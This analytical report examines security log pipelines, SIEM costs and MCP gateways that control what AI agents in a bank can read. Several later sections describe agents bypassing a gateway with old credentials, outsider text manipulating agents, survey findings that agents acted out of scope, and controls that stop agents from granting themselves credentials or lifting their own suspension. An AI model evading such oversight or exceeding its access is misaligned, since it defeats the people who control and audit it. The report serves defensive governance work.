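Splunk's complaint about a "middleware tax" led to a simple rule for a pipeline that deletes data. A pipeline that sends data to an archive must also save enough to cover the archive's price. Let *s*, *a* and *p* be the prices per gigabyte of the SIEM, the archive and the pipeline, and let *r* be the share of the data that goes to the archive instead of the SIEM.

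With the pipeline, each original gigabyte costs *p* + (1 − *r*)*s* + *ra* instead of *s*, so the company saves money when

*r*(*s* − *a*) > *p*

Microsoft publishes enough prices to work this out for Sentinel. UnderDefense's *Microsoft Sentinel Pricing* lists them for the East US region as of 20 October 2026. A customer that doesn't commit to a daily volume pays $4.30 per gigabyte, while one that commits to 2,000 gigabytes a day pays $2.40, including for anything above that amount. The price without a commitment is $5.59 in the West US region, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Sentinel Pricing Explained* (2026).

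Sentinel's data lake is far cheaper. Microsoft charges 5 cents per gigabyte to take data in, 10 cents to process it and 2.6 cents a month to store it. For storage, Microsoft counts six gigabytes of raw data as one, so storing an original gigabyte for a year adds 5.2 cents, for a total of 20.2 cents.

DataBahn's price is harder to find. Its listing on Amazon's marketplace shows one cent for a 12-month contract, clearly a placeholder. According to the listing, DataBahn charges for the data it receives before filtering, so a customer pays *p* on every gigabyte, including those the pipeline removes. Cribl charges 32 cents per gigabyte when it runs the pipeline in its own cloud and 26 cents in a hybrid arrangement. Shah (2026) gives a similar range of 27 to 32 cents. The calculation below uses Cribl's 32 cents, but DataBahn could charge more or less.

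One security leader told Taylor and Aghaizu that a pipeline processed more than three terabytes a day and forwarded less than half. The table shows daily costs for a company with three terabytes, or 3,000 gigabytes, a day. The lake column includes a year's storage for each day's data.

| Share sent to the lake | SIEM | Lake | Pipeline | Total per day | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no pipeline | $7,200 | $0 | $0 | $7,200 | |
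| 25% | $5,400 | $152 | $960 | $6,512 | $251,000 |
| 40% | $4,464 | $242 | $960 | $5,666 | $560,000 |
| 50% | $3,720 | $303 | $960 | $4,983 | $809,000 |
| 70% | $2,277 | $424 | $960 | $3,661 | $1,292,000 |

The company breaks even when it sends about 15 percent of its data to the lake. If it paid the full $4.30 for Sentinel, 8 percent would be enough. Axoflow's fairly modest 25 percent is above both thresholds. The savings are slightly smaller than the formula gives, because a company that sends less data to Sentinel loses some of its volume discount.

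But the table compares a pipeline only with doing nothing. Sentinel's customers can instead send whole categories of logs to Microsoft's lake, without buying another company's pipeline. Microsoft recommends the lake for high-volume firewall, network and proxy logs, and customers can also filter Windows security events at the source.

If the company could move half its data that way, it would pay $4,023 a day, $960 less than with a separate pipeline that moved the same half. The separate pipeline would have to move about 64 percent of the data to match that cost. It might manage this, because it can trim individual records that Microsoft's customers would otherwise keep in full. It could also help a company that has several SIEMs or wants to leave Microsoft. Still, DataBahn's salespeople should have to show what their product removes beyond what the SIEM's own tools can.

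A pipeline also saves less when the SIEM is cheaper. CrowdStrike says SpareBank 1, a group of Norwegian savings banks, saves $2 million a year in licensing and infrastructure after moving to CrowdStrike's log management product. If the SIEM in the example cost 80 cents per gigabyte, a pipeline at Cribl's price would have to divert more than half the data to break even.

### The cost of having a model read the data

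In its funding announcement, DataBahn (2026) also said customers would have "dramatically lower" costs for AI tokens, as well as for storage, computing and moving data, but it gave no figures.

At about four bytes per token, three terabytes of logs a day is 750 billion tokens. Removing 70 percent leaves 225 billion, enough to fill a one-million-token context window 225,000 times a day, or between two and three times a second.

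At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, reading all of that would cost $225,000 a day, nearly a hundred times what Sentinel charges to take in the same data. It might also work poorly, because the failed logins could be in one context window and the door records in another.

An agent can avoid this by searching. If it investigates the clerk's account with six searches that each return 50 records of 400 tokens, it retrieves 120,000 tokens, about one six-millionth of the day's telemetry. Reduction alone leaves a little less than a third of the telemetry.

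Reduction can still shorten the retrieved records. The agent reprocesses its earlier results at each step, so six searches add up to 420,000 tokens, or 42 cents at the invented price. If the pipeline had shortened each record by 70 percent, the cost would be about 13 cents. A bank that ran 1,000 such investigations a day would save $294 a day, compared with more than $3,500 a day from sending 70 percent of its data to the lake. Enrichment could reduce token use further by making some searches unnecessary, but the total token savings would still be small compared with the SIEM savings.

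Falling AI prices make the token savings less important. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, falling prices would take less than six months to match a 70 percent reduction, and about six years to match the reduction that the agent's searches achieve.

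A bank's own bill probably won't fall that fast, because Epoch AI's estimate is for a fixed level of performance, and a bank may prefer to buy a better model each year or run more investigations. But if cheap models become good enough to read logs, banks will have less reason to pay a pipeline company to save tokens.

Security companies can already save money by using different models for different work. Vega, a security company that Anthropic features as a customer, uses lighter Claude models to analyze and summarize large volumes of logs, and reserves the deepest reasoning for confirmed alerts. This lowers the price per token without removing any data, though Vega still has to decide which logs its models should read.

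### How reduction can hide an attack

Reduction is most dangerous when it removes data that an alert depends on. Suppose an attacker tries 500 passwords on the clerk's account in four minutes, and then one works. That meets the SIEM's rule of twenty failures within five minutes followed by a success. Whether the SIEM raises an alert depends on how the pipeline treated the records.

| What the pipeline sends to the SIEM | Result |
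|---|---|
| All 501 records | The SIEM raises an alert |
| One merged failure without a count, and the success | No alert, because the SIEM finds only one failure |
| One merged failure with a count of 500, and the success | An alert only if the rule adds up the counts |
| A random tenth of the records | A 90 percent chance of no alert, because the success is probably missing |
| The failures but no successful logins | No alert |
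| Nothing, because all logins go to the lake | No alert |

Merging 500 nearly identical failures into one loses the evidence, which was their number, even though the 99.8 percent cut in records looks very good on a chart of data volume.

Adding a count preserves that evidence, but the bank also has to change the rule. Most simple rules of this kind count records, so a record with "500" in a new field still counts as one failure. The merged record also needs the times of the first and last attempts to show whether the failures happened in four minutes or over a whole day.

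Whoever configures the pipeline has to choose carefully which records it merges. If it groups failed logins by network address and drops the account names, 500 attempts on one account look the same as one attempt on each of 500 accounts. The second pattern often means an attacker is trying a common password on every account, which calls for a different response.

Summaries can also arrive late, because a pipeline that merges five minutes of records can't send the total until the five minutes are up. In the clerk's case, the attacker opened the page for approving transfers five minutes after logging in, so a delay that long could matter a great deal.

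Sampling works well for measurements but badly for rare events. A 10 percent sample of a million website visits gives a very good estimate of the average loading time. But if an intruder leaves only five records and the pipeline has a one in ten chance of keeping each record, there is a 59 percent chance that it keeps none of them.

The SACR guide suggests filtering out routine successful logins, but this can also remove suspicious ones. The login at 2:18 succeeded with the correct password, and only the failures before it made it suspicious. A filter could hold successful logins for a few minutes and forward any that follow a run of failures. That would add work for the pipeline, and someone would have to anticipate the pattern when setting up the filter.

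The SACR guide warns elsewhere that companies that filter aggressively to save money risk "missed threats", but it doesn't estimate how many. Exabeam says its joint product with DataBahn reduces data volume while "maintaining detection quality", but that claim needs to be tested with known attacks.

Anand and colleagues compared raw and compact logs to test how well language models read them. They didn't test whether a SIEM's fixed rules still work after a company has merged or sampled its records.

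A bank could test its own rules without waiting for better research. It could replay records from past attacks and security exercises, once in full and once through the pipeline, and compare the alerts. It should repeat the test after every filter change, including those suggested by an AI assistant such as Cruz.

Even then, staff may struggle to find out why a record is missing. An anonymous reviewer on DataBahn's marketplace listing, who uses the product with Sentinel, wrote in May 2026 that problems such as dropped logs "can sometimes lack clear visibility". This is one complaint among five mostly favorable reviews, so it doesn't show that the problem is common. Buyers could use a product demonstration to check how quickly an engineer can trace one missing login.

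### What a full copy costs

Customers can keep a full copy of their data in a data lake, which gives pipeline vendors a good answer to fears of lost evidence. Exabeam includes such a copy in its joint product with DataBahn.

Storing the copy costs little. At Microsoft's prices, a company with three terabytes of data a day would pay $606 a day to archive all of it, including a year's storage. Archiving only the 70 percent it had kept out of the SIEM would cost $182 less. That difference is about 5 percent of what the pipeline saves, so a company that can afford a pipeline should nearly always keep the copy.

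But a full copy doesn't restore the missing alert, because Sentinel doesn't run its alert rules on data that is only in the lake. All 500 failures could be there unnoticed. The bank could schedule its own searches of the lake, but Microsoft charges half a cent for each gigabyte a query scans. Searching a full day's data would cost $15, and running 100 different searches like that each day would cost $1,500. The searches would also find the attack later than a rule in the SIEM would.

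Investigations also become slower, because analysts have another store to search and some of the cheapest cloud archives take hours to return a file. DataBahn says that companies using cheaper storage "solved a cost problem but created a search problem", and that their investigations last days and their teams abandon long searches because of the expense. DataBahn has a reason to make the problem sound serious, because it sells a search product to fix it, but it also sells the data reduction that helps cause it.

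The fees depend heavily on how much data a search scans. If the analyst asks what the contractor's laptop has done in the past ninety days, a query that scans everything covers 270,000 gigabytes and costs $1,350. A query that scans only login records, at 50 gigabytes a day, costs $22.50.

AI agents could run up these charges quickly. Microsoft doesn't charge for the MCP server that connects agents to Sentinel, but it charges for the queries agents run on the lake. UnderDefense advises customers to budget for agents' queries as they would for an analyst's. If each of the bank's 1,000 daily investigations required three searches of 100 gigabytes each, the fees would come to $1,500 a day. That is nearly half of what the company in the example saves by sending 70 percent of its data to the lake, and more than three times what the agents' tokens would cost at the invented price.

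A good index could cut those fees by directing each search to the few relevant files. DataBahn says its Indicator Index makes long searches "far less costly", but gives no figure. A bank whose agents search the lake all day should ask for one, because how much data each search scans could affect its bill as much as the percentage the pipeline removes.

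## Whether one gateway can govern what agents read

The bank's agents can incur large search fees because they can reach so much data. At six searches per investigation and 50 records per search, 1,000 investigations a day would involve reading 300,000 records. An analyst who read one record every ten seconds for eight hours would read 2,880, so the agents would read about as much as 100 analysts.

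Agents often have far more access than their work requires. A developer may give an agent an employee's login or a *service account*, which is a login for a program. Redpanda's *Agentic AI needs governance it can't ignore* (2026) gives the example of an agent that needs one board in the project-tracking tool Jira but has a credential that opens all fifty. If a customer had pasted a secret key into a support ticket, the agent could read the ticket and repeat the key in answer to an innocent question, without breaking any rule.

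Many of the connections are also poorly secured. CData's *Enterprise MCP Security Best Practices for 2026* cites an Astrix Security study of more than 5,200 MCP servers, 53 percent of which used fixed, hard-coded secrets. According to Neo4j's *From Identity Vacuum to Identity Driven Access Control*, most MCP servers can't tell one user from another by default.

Agents can also join records that reveal little on their own. A web log might show that a device at a certain network address visited a cancer clinic's appointment page. The address-assignment log shows which laptop had that address, and the inventory shows who has the laptop. Together, these records suggest that a particular employee may be ill. An analyst could work this out too, but would need a reason to try. DataBahn's knowledge graph, Reef, connects addresses to owners automatically, which helps an agent investigate a break-in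 but also makes prying easier.

Three surveys from 2026 found that companies were more confident in their control of agents than their practices justified. One survey covered 1,100 IT and security decision-makers (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*). Syskit surveyed 327 people responsible for Microsoft 365 at US and UK organizations (Poireault, 2026, *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools*). A survey for Cequence Security covered 202 technology and security leaders (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*).

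| Survey | What respondents believed | What they did or could do |
|---|---|---|
| Zorz, 1,100 people | 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and systems | 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes |
| Poireault, 327 people | 91% were confident they knew which agents were active and what they could reach | 22% had a formal policy on what agents may access |
| Mascellino, 202 people | 94% were at least somewhat confident that agents had no more access than they needed | 32.7% gave agents only the access they needed |

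The gap between the two columns is hard to dismiss, because respondents had little reason to make their own controls look weak. In the largest of the three surveys, about a quarter also said an agent had accessed data it shouldn't have. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reported similar doubts among 3,600 decision-makers. However, security companies benefit from worrying numbers, and "out of scope" could cover anything from a trivial mistake to a serious leak.

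### One request through the gateway

DataBahn's answer is MCP Hub, a single gateway that agents use instead of connecting to each store separately. Suppose an analyst asks the bank's agent whether the payments clerk was on leave when the failed logins began. The agent needs the leave calendar, which is in the staff database. A well-designed gateway would do the following:

1. Identify the agent and the analyst it acts for. In a reference design from AWS, a token that proves the user's identity travels with the request.
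2. Check whether this analyst may read the calendar through this agent.
3. Run the query, preferably under the analyst's own permissions. Workato's *MCP Gateway* can do this instead of using a shared service account.
4. Mask whatever the agent doesn't need. It needs the dates of the clerk's leave but not the reason, which might be medical.
5. Record who asked, through which agent, and what the gateway allowed.

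All of this is general practice, but DataBahn has described only part of it for MCP Hub. Redpanda has published much more detail about its competing gateway, Agentic Data Plane.

| Step | DataBahn's MCP Hub | Redpanda's Agentic Data Plane |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Launch announcement gives no method | Gives each agent an identity and links its actions to a user |
| Check permission | Applies permissions, with no detail about the rules | Refuses any request that no rule permits |
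| Run the query | Gives agents access to connected systems | Uses a shared credential or the user's own sign-in, depending on the system |
| Mask | Not mentioned for the gateway, though the pipeline can mask records in transit | Can mask, remove or filter data before the model reads it, as a preview feature |
| Record | Promises a "full audit trail" | Logs the user, the resource and the decision |

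MCP Hub may well do more than DataBahn announced, since large customers would ask about these features. Masking is the first one to ask about, because DataBahn's search now covers raw storage that never went through its pipeline, so the pipeline hasn't masked personal details there. Unless MCP Hub masks the results itself, an agent could read whatever is in those files.

Some requests also have no person behind them to identify. After the successful login at 2:18, the bank's agent started work without waiting for an analyst. DataBahn promises agents "the same access your analysts have", but a junior analyst and the head of fraud investigation probably have different access. According to Redpanda's *Manage Access Policies*, an agent working without a person needs its own permissions. A new agent can see which tools exist but can't call any until somebody grants it access.

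According to Forrester's *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack*, current standards for recording agents' activity capture what happened but not which business policy applied. The bank would want both in the audit trail, so that an auditor could tell whether a search of staff records followed the rules.

### How tightly Redpanda limits an agent

Redpanda's gateway sits between an agent and the models and tools it uses. It enforces rules outside the model, so the agent can't change a rule or get around one by arguing. Built-in rules also stop agents from issuing themselves new credentials or lifting their own suspension.

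Redpanda has been less consistent about which permissions an agent has when it acts for a person. An earlier version of its product overview said the agent had only the permissions that it and the user both held. *What is an Agentic Data Plane?* (2026) went further and described access narrower than the user's. But the current overview says that Redpanda authorizes each action as the user, and that the agent's own identity "does not widen or narrow that check". The agent's configuration, such as which MCP servers it connects to, still limits its reach. If the analyst can read the leave calendar and the agent connects to it, the agent can read it too, unless the bank masks or filters the results.

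Masking can also fail when a field is renamed. Suppose the bank hides a field named `leave_reason`, and a software update renames it `absence_reason`. According to Redpanda's *Shape Tool Data with Data Policies*, a strict rule blocks the request when it can't find the field. But rules that customers create in Redpanda's form accept a missing field by default, so the renamed field would reach the agent unmasked. An allowlist avoids this by keeping only the fields someone has explicitly chosen.

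Masking a value also doesn't hide which records contain it. Redpanda warns that someone who can filter on a masked column may still learn whether a particular value is there, and advises customers to withhold the query tool from people who mustn't know.

Masking too much could ruin an investigation. Salesforce found that masking often hides details agents need to work accurately. If the gateway replaced every account name with the same placeholder, the agent couldn't tell which failed logins belonged to the same account. Redpanda can instead replace each name with a *hash*, a code that stays the same each time that name appears. The agent could then count failures per account without seeing whose accounts they were.

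### Requests that avoid the gateway

A gateway can only block requests that are sent through it. An agent with an old password for the data lake can query it directly, and an agent on an analyst's laptop may be able to read the files there. Redpanda draws its live map of agents from traffic through its own product, so an agent that takes another route won't appear, even though the company advertises that "if an agent is running, it's on the graph". Mascellino reports that 47 percent of respondents lacked a reliable inventory of their agents, so many companies wouldn't know which ones to redirect through a gateway.

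The bank can close most of the other routes by revoking old passwords and setting its stores to accept agents' queries only from the gateway. This takes work, but so does managing access without a gateway. Palo Alto Networks' *Secure AI Agents* points out that a company with ten MCP servers might otherwise have ten separate sets of policies and logs to manage. Tyler Akidau, Redpanda's chief technology officer, makes the same argument for "a central point" in Help Net Security's *Redpanda brings identity, policy control, and data governance to AI agents*.

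However, analysts still need direct access to some stores, and an agent using an analyst's login could look just like the analyst. The stores should therefore keep their own access rules. MongoDB's *Security, Governance, and Auditability*, for example, describes how an AI client can act under the user's own database identity. An agent that bypassed the gateway would then still be subject to that user's limits.

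The bank may also end up with more than one gateway, since Bain notes that Databricks includes one in its platform. If DataBahn's gateway handled the web logs and Databricks' handled the device inventory, neither would have a full record of the searches that connected an employee to the cancer clinic. Even a single gateway would allow each of those searches if it checked them separately, but its log would contain all of them, so the bank could at least discover the connection afterwards.

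### Access that a task doesn't need

Analysts need wide access because they can't predict where an investigation will lead. Employers accept the risk partly because people read slowly and can lose their jobs for snooping. Neither restraint works on an agent, so giving agents the same access as analysts is a poor default.

Copying employees' permissions also copies any mistakes in them. In the survey that Poireault reported, 41 percent of organizations had SharePoint file-sharing sites open to all staff. While 83 percent said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data, only 4 percent could produce a complete access report for an auditor within an hour. A forgotten file open to all staff does little harm while nobody looks for it, but an agent's search may find it.

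DataBahn could reasonably reply that its promise sets a maximum, and that customers can give each agent less access. The promise would still keep DataBahn from favoring Lumen, as long as a bank can choose to give an outside agent as much access as an analyst has.

Very narrow limits could make an agent miss evidence. If it could read only login records, it would miss the contractor's badge opening a side door at 1:52. A sensible compromise would let the agent search login, door and device records freely but require an analyst's approval for staff records in each case. That requires checking permission at the time of the request, which only 34.2 percent of Mascellino's respondents did.

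Somebody also has to decide what each agent needs. Only a quarter of Zorz's respondents named an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls for AI, the lowest share for any control. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio thinks companies put off this work because they don't want to disrupt a useful agent. They plan to tighten its access once they understand it better, he says, "but that day rarely comes". A gateway won't fix this, because it can only enforce rules that somebody has written.

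Narrow limits are also useful because text written by outsiders, which can appear in emails, support tickets and even logs, may mislead an agent. Access rules alone don't prevent this, because the agent may be allowed to read the record. Redpanda claimed in an earlier overview that its policies prevented such manipulation altogether. In the current one, it claims only that a manipulated agent can't make a tool call that its policy denies, which is much more believable.

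### One target and one point of failure

A gateway to every data store is a valuable target for attackers because it may hold credentials for all of them. Its records can be just as sensitive. Redpanda calls full transcripts of agents' work the most sensitive thing its system produces, because they contain every question and answer. Smaller systems can leak too. TechIntelPro reports that work-management software maker Asana temporarily disabled its MCP feature because of a data leak.

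Redpanda responds by running its gateway only in the customer's own cloud account, where one firewall rule can cut off Redpanda's access. Customers can also have the gateway record an agent's activity without the full content, though an investigator would then have less evidence. DataBahn lets customers run its pipeline engine in their own cloud, but it didn't say in its launch announcement whether MCP Hub can run there. The "customer-owned keys" it promised might limit the damage from a break-in at DataBahn, depending on what they unlock.

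Running the gateway in the customer's own cloud doesn't protect the customer from a mistake in the gateway's software. Redpanda's *Release Notes* (2026) describe an update on 10 November that extended some existing access policies to cover tool calls. A policy that didn't apply to a tool before the update could start allowing agents to use it, without anyone at the customer editing the policy. If each data store had separate controls, one vendor's update would be less likely to change access to all of them. After every update, the bank should rerun a set of requests that the gateway ought to refuse.

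Outages are easier to plan for. Until an update on 27 October, requests to Redpanda's gateway could fail briefly during upgrades. Running several copies of a gateway helps, but a gateway that works 99.9 percent of the time is still down for almost nine hours a year. During those hours, the bank's agents should lose access, because the gateway is there to check what they read. Analysts need an emergency route to the data stores that has its own log and doesn't depend on the gateway, in case an outage comes during an attack.

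In return, the bank gets one place to stop an agent that misbehaves. On 28 October, Redpanda added a control that blocks every call an agent makes or receives through the gateway, including calls in progress. Only 32.2 percent of Mascellino's respondents could detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes. In a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security company Trellix, detection and response took an average of 15 hours (Pogorelec, 2026, *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*). But Redpanda's control works only on calls that go through the gateway, so an agent that still had its own password for the data lake could keep searching it.

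## What the sales figures and customers show about demand

DataBahn gave four figures in its July 2026 funding announcement to show that companies are paying for its product, and The Next Web took them as a sign that "the pitch is landing". DataBahn seems to be selling well, but outsiders can't tell from these figures how large it is or whether its customers want a data layer for AI agents.

| Figure | What it measures | What DataBahn didn't disclose |
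|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth above 400% | The rise in revenue over a year | Revenue in either year |
| Net revenue retention of 180% | What existing customers pay now, as a share of what they paid a year earlier | The number of customers, and how it counts them |
| Zero customer churn | The share of customers that have left | How many contracts have come up for renewal |
| Proof-of-concept win rate of 97% | The share of trials that end in a sale | The number of trials, and what counts as a win |

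### A fivefold increase from an unknown start

If DataBahn's revenue was 100 a year earlier, growth of 400 percent brings it to 500. If the retention figure covers the same year and all of the earlier customers, those customers now supply 180 and new ones supply the other 320, or 64 percent of revenue.

Both rates are far above normal. SaaS Capital's *2026 Private SaaS Company Growth Rate Benchmarks* gives median growth of 25 percent for private software companies with outside investors, and Aleph's *Net revenue retention (NRR) benchmarks for SaaS in 2026* (2026) gives median net revenue retention of 102 percent. But very small companies can grow very fast. At its growth rate, DataBahn could have gone from $300,000 to $1.5 million, or from $5 million to $25 million. To add $100 million in a year, roughly what Cribl added in 2025, it would have had to start with $25 million.

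The win rate allows a very rough estimate of DataBahn's size. If the company rounded to the nearest percent, it must have run at least 29 trials and won at least 28, because one loss in 28 would make the rate 96 percent. At Cribl's price of 32 cents per gigabyte, a company with three terabytes of data a day would pay about $350,000 a year, so 28 such customers would bring in almost $10 million a year. DataBahn's prices, the size of its customers and the number of wins could all be very different.

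The retention figure could reflect broad growth or one big account. If ten customers each paid $100,000 and one of them raised its spending to $900,000, net revenue retention would be 180 percent even though the other nine spent no more than before.

Customers can also end up paying more without deciding to, because DataBahn charges by volume and their machines produce more records each year. This probably explains only a little of the increase, since the median, according to Aleph, is 108 percent for companies that charge by usage and 98 percent for those that charge per user. More likely, large customers started with part of their business and then connected the rest.

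The accounting method could also raise the retention figure. A customer that signed a $120,000 annual contract in the middle of one year would account for $60,000 of revenue that year and $120,000 the next, which looks like 200 percent retention. Companies can avoid this by comparing the annual value of contracts on two dates, but DataBahn hasn't said how it calculates retention.

DataBahn also sells mostly through partners. Taylor and Aghaizu list EY, PwC and Wipro among the firms that use it to provide security services to their own clients. If DataBahn counts such a firm as one customer, each client the firm adds would look like growth from an existing customer.

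### Few chances to lose a customer

Zero churn would be remarkable at a mature company. The SaaS CFO's *Your 88% GRR Benchmark Is Gone. The New Median Is 84%* reports that the median business software company kept 84 percent of its existing revenue in 2025, excluding any extra purchases by existing customers. DataBahn's figure counts customers rather than revenue, so a customer that halved its spending would still count as retained.

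DataBahn is also too young to have had many renewals. Nareshkumar told Pulse 2.0 that very large companies began to join in late 2024. A customer that signed a one-year contract then would have renewed once by July 2026, and one that signed for three years would not yet have had to decide whether to renew. If new customers supply 64 percent of revenue, most of it comes from companies that have probably never faced a renewal.

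A perfect record over so few renewals could easily be luck. If each customer had a 10 percent chance of leaving when its contract ended, DataBahn would have a 35 percent chance of keeping all of its first ten. After 30 renewals, the chance of a perfect record would be only 4 percent. So if the record still holds in two years, it will be much stronger evidence that customers rarely leave.

DataBahn's 97 percent win rate in trials has a similar problem. In these trials, called *proofs of concept*, possible customers test the product on their own systems before buying. Trials take up a lot of a vendor's staff time, so vendors have good reason to run them only for buyers who are close to a decision, and DataBahn's partners may have screened out the doubtful ones. The rate also leaves out companies that chose Cribl without testing DataBahn or decided that Microsoft's own filters were enough. Still,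 a pipeline that often broke on real data would be unlikely to win 97 percent of its trials, so the figure is decent evidence that the product works.

### What the named customers bought

The best evidence of demand for supplying company data to AI agents comes from MVB Bank, a DataBahn customer in West Virginia. Parrish Gunnels, the bank's chief information security officer, said in the funding announcement that DataBahn was "key in supporting our fleet of AI agents". He said the product accepts data in several formats and applies the bank's regulatory requirements, audit controls and validation processes in one place. The bank has saved money and moved staff to governance and risk work.

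This is close to what Santhana says every company will need. But Gunnels didn't say what the agents do, how many there are or which data they get through DataBahn. MVB is also a fairly small bank, with $3.3 billion in total assets according to its *Investor Presentation* (2026), so its experience is weak evidence of what the Fortune 100 companies on DataBahn's customer list are doing.

MVB seems keen on AI. In August it hired Bretton AI to review alerts about possible money laundering, with an analyst checking the AI's work before it goes to the bank, according to ATM Marketplace's *MVB Bank selects Bretton AI for AI managed services* (2026). But a bank that buys agents as a service may rely on the provider to get them the right data.

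The Canada Pension Plan Investment Board, which invests the national pension fund, bought DataBahn to solve an older problem. Ricardo Henry, who is in charge of the board's security architecture and engineering, didn't mention AI. He said the board had telemetry spread over several platforms and teams. Each new log source required custom work, and the board had limited insight into whether critical systems were sending logs at all. DataBahn gave it a standard way to add sources and find gaps.

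BD, a large maker of medical devices, didn't mention AI agents either. Mark Ruiz, a senior director for cyber risk, told Taylor and Aghaizu that years of acquisitions had left the company with twelve copies of Microsoft Sentinel. In less than six weeks, DataBahn helped merge them into one system that included records from connected devices and industrial equipment. Sunrun credited DataBahn with large savings but didn't mention AI agents.

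BD's problem is common enough that a Cribl customer had a very similar one. Cribl's *Industrial Automation Manufacturer Achieves 50% Cost Savings* (2026) describes a company that had four SIEMs after a series of mergers. The company changed SIEMs in three months and halved its data storage costs. Companies would need this kind of work even if AI agents didn't exist.

One of the four named customers talks about agents, and all four speakers work in security. DataBahn's other publicity also focuses on security. The titles of all three cases in *DataBahn B2B Case Studies & Customer Successes* are about cutting SIEM costs or the amount of data a SIEM takes in. According to TFiR, DataBahn's customers consistently report three benefits: more time for analysts, faster SIEM migrations and lower data costs. *Microsoft partners with DataBahn to accelerate enterprise deployments for Microsoft Sentinel*,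 by Microsoft employee JamesAde (March 2026), also presents the product as a way to add, normalize, route and govern security data.

A few quotations are a poor sample, and the comments from BD and Sunrun appeared in November 2025, eight months before the funding announcement. But DataBahn chose the two customers quoted in its July announcement, which was mostly about agents, and only one of them mentioned agents. If many large customers were already using DataBahn to supply agents, the company would probably have found a second one willing to say so.

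DataBahn published its 400 percent growth figure five days before it launched its expanded search product for analysts and agents, so the launch can't explain the growth. Most of that growth probably came from demand for a pipeline.

That could still lead to demand for an agent layer. Taylor and Aghaizu found that security teams bought pipelines "to reduce log costs, but they stayed because of control". A customer that has already connected hundreds of sources to DataBahn could give an agent access to them fairly cheaply, and might prefer that to buying another product.

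### Cribl grew large before it turned to agents

Cribl shows how large an independent company can grow on the older demand. In February, Cribl (2026) announced that its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, had passed $300 million in 2025, up from $200 million in December 2024. It said its customers included about half of the Fortune 100. Its customer count rose by more than 25 percent in its last fiscal year and its recurring revenue by more than 40 percent, so the average customer was paying roughly 12 percent more.

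Very little of this could have come from supplying data to agents. Cribl was already promoting what it calls "agentic telemetry", but in November 2025 Taylor and Aghaizu judged the fully agentic part of that plan "mostly aspirational". Cribl's AI features at the time mainly helped people write queries and build pipelines.

Cribl's chief executive, Clint Sharp, expects agents to increase demand in a different way. Agents run continuously, so they send far more queries and produce far more logs than people do. Somebody has to collect and store those logs, whether or not a separate layer decides what the agents read. Because DataBahn charges by volume, it could earn more as AI spreads even if its bet on an agent layer fails.

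In July, Cribl (2026) said it was buying CardinalOps, an Israeli company that checks which kinds of attack a customer's detection rules would miss and repairs faulty rules. CRN's *Cribl Acquires CardinalOps In Move To Expand Into Security Operations* reports that the companies didn't disclose the price, and that many people expect Cribl to go public in the next few years. Cribl presented the purchase as the foundation for an alternative to the SIEM, and launched that alternative in September.

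Cribl also sells a control plane for AI traffic, so it is pursuing both markets. But it knows more than almost anybody about what pipeline customers want, and it spent money on a product that companies already budget for. That suggests it doesn't expect agents alone to provide enough growth soon.

The purchase may also reduce demand for pipelines. Michael Mumcuoglu, CardinalOps' chief executive, wants a SIEM whose customers "pay for better protection, not more data volume". If Cribl sold its SIEM that way and other vendors followed, companies would have much less reason to buy a pipeline to cut their SIEM bills. Most of DataBahn's published customer stories are about those savings.

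### What the funding rounds show

Investors have funded several other companies that expect agents to need better access to data. PhoenixAI, formerly CelerData, raised $80 million in June 2026, twice the size of DataBahn's round (Dotson, 2026, *PhoenixAI raises $80M to drive the development of agentic AI-ready database technology*). The company sells a database for questions that involve millions of rows, such as which ten customers' revenue grew fastest in the past 90 days. It is betting that existing databases will be too slow when thousands of agents ask such questions at once.

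Keewano raised $12 million in September for a database that keeps each customer's or device's events together, in order (Gillin, 2026, *Startup Keewano launches agent-focused database and pulls in $12M in funding*). An agent investigating the payments clerk could read the account's whole history in one place. Keewano also lets an agent send a small program to the database to filter the events there and return only what the model needs.

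Mark Kardashov, Keewano's chief executive, says customers have reported using about 84 percent fewer tokens than when they queried Snowflake or Google's BigQuery directly. If those reports are accurate, a database could do much of the selection that DataBahn wants to do in a pipeline. Kardashov says, "We don't have pipelines," but Keewano's customers still need some way to collect events and send them to the database, so a company could use both products.

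Together with Euno's $23 million for business definitions, these rounds come to $155 million. The four companies disagree about what agents lack: faster databases, ordered histories, agreed definitions or selected telemetry. Investors expect companies to spend heavily on data for agents, but the rounds don't show which of these products companies will buy.

Venture investors also don't need to think a company will probably succeed. If success returned ten times the investment and failure returned nothing, a one in ten chance of success would be enough to break even on average. Insight Partners very likely saw DataBahn's revenue and contracts before it invested, so its decision is still better evidence of demand than a press release. But Insight's Max Wolff said customers call DataBahn "foundational to their future security architecture", which sounds more like demand for a security pipeline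 than for a layer that serves every agent in a company.

Sales are better evidence of demand than funding. The Information's *Why Revenue Is Hopping at Data Observability Startups* reports that growing use of AI agents has brought a "revenue windfall" to a group of startups that compete with Snowflake, Databricks and Datadog. One of them, ClickHouse, has more than $350 million in annual recurring revenue. But ClickHouse sells a database, so it can earn more when agents send more queries. DataBahn needs customers to buy a separate product that selects the data agents read, and it hasn't said how many customers pay for it.
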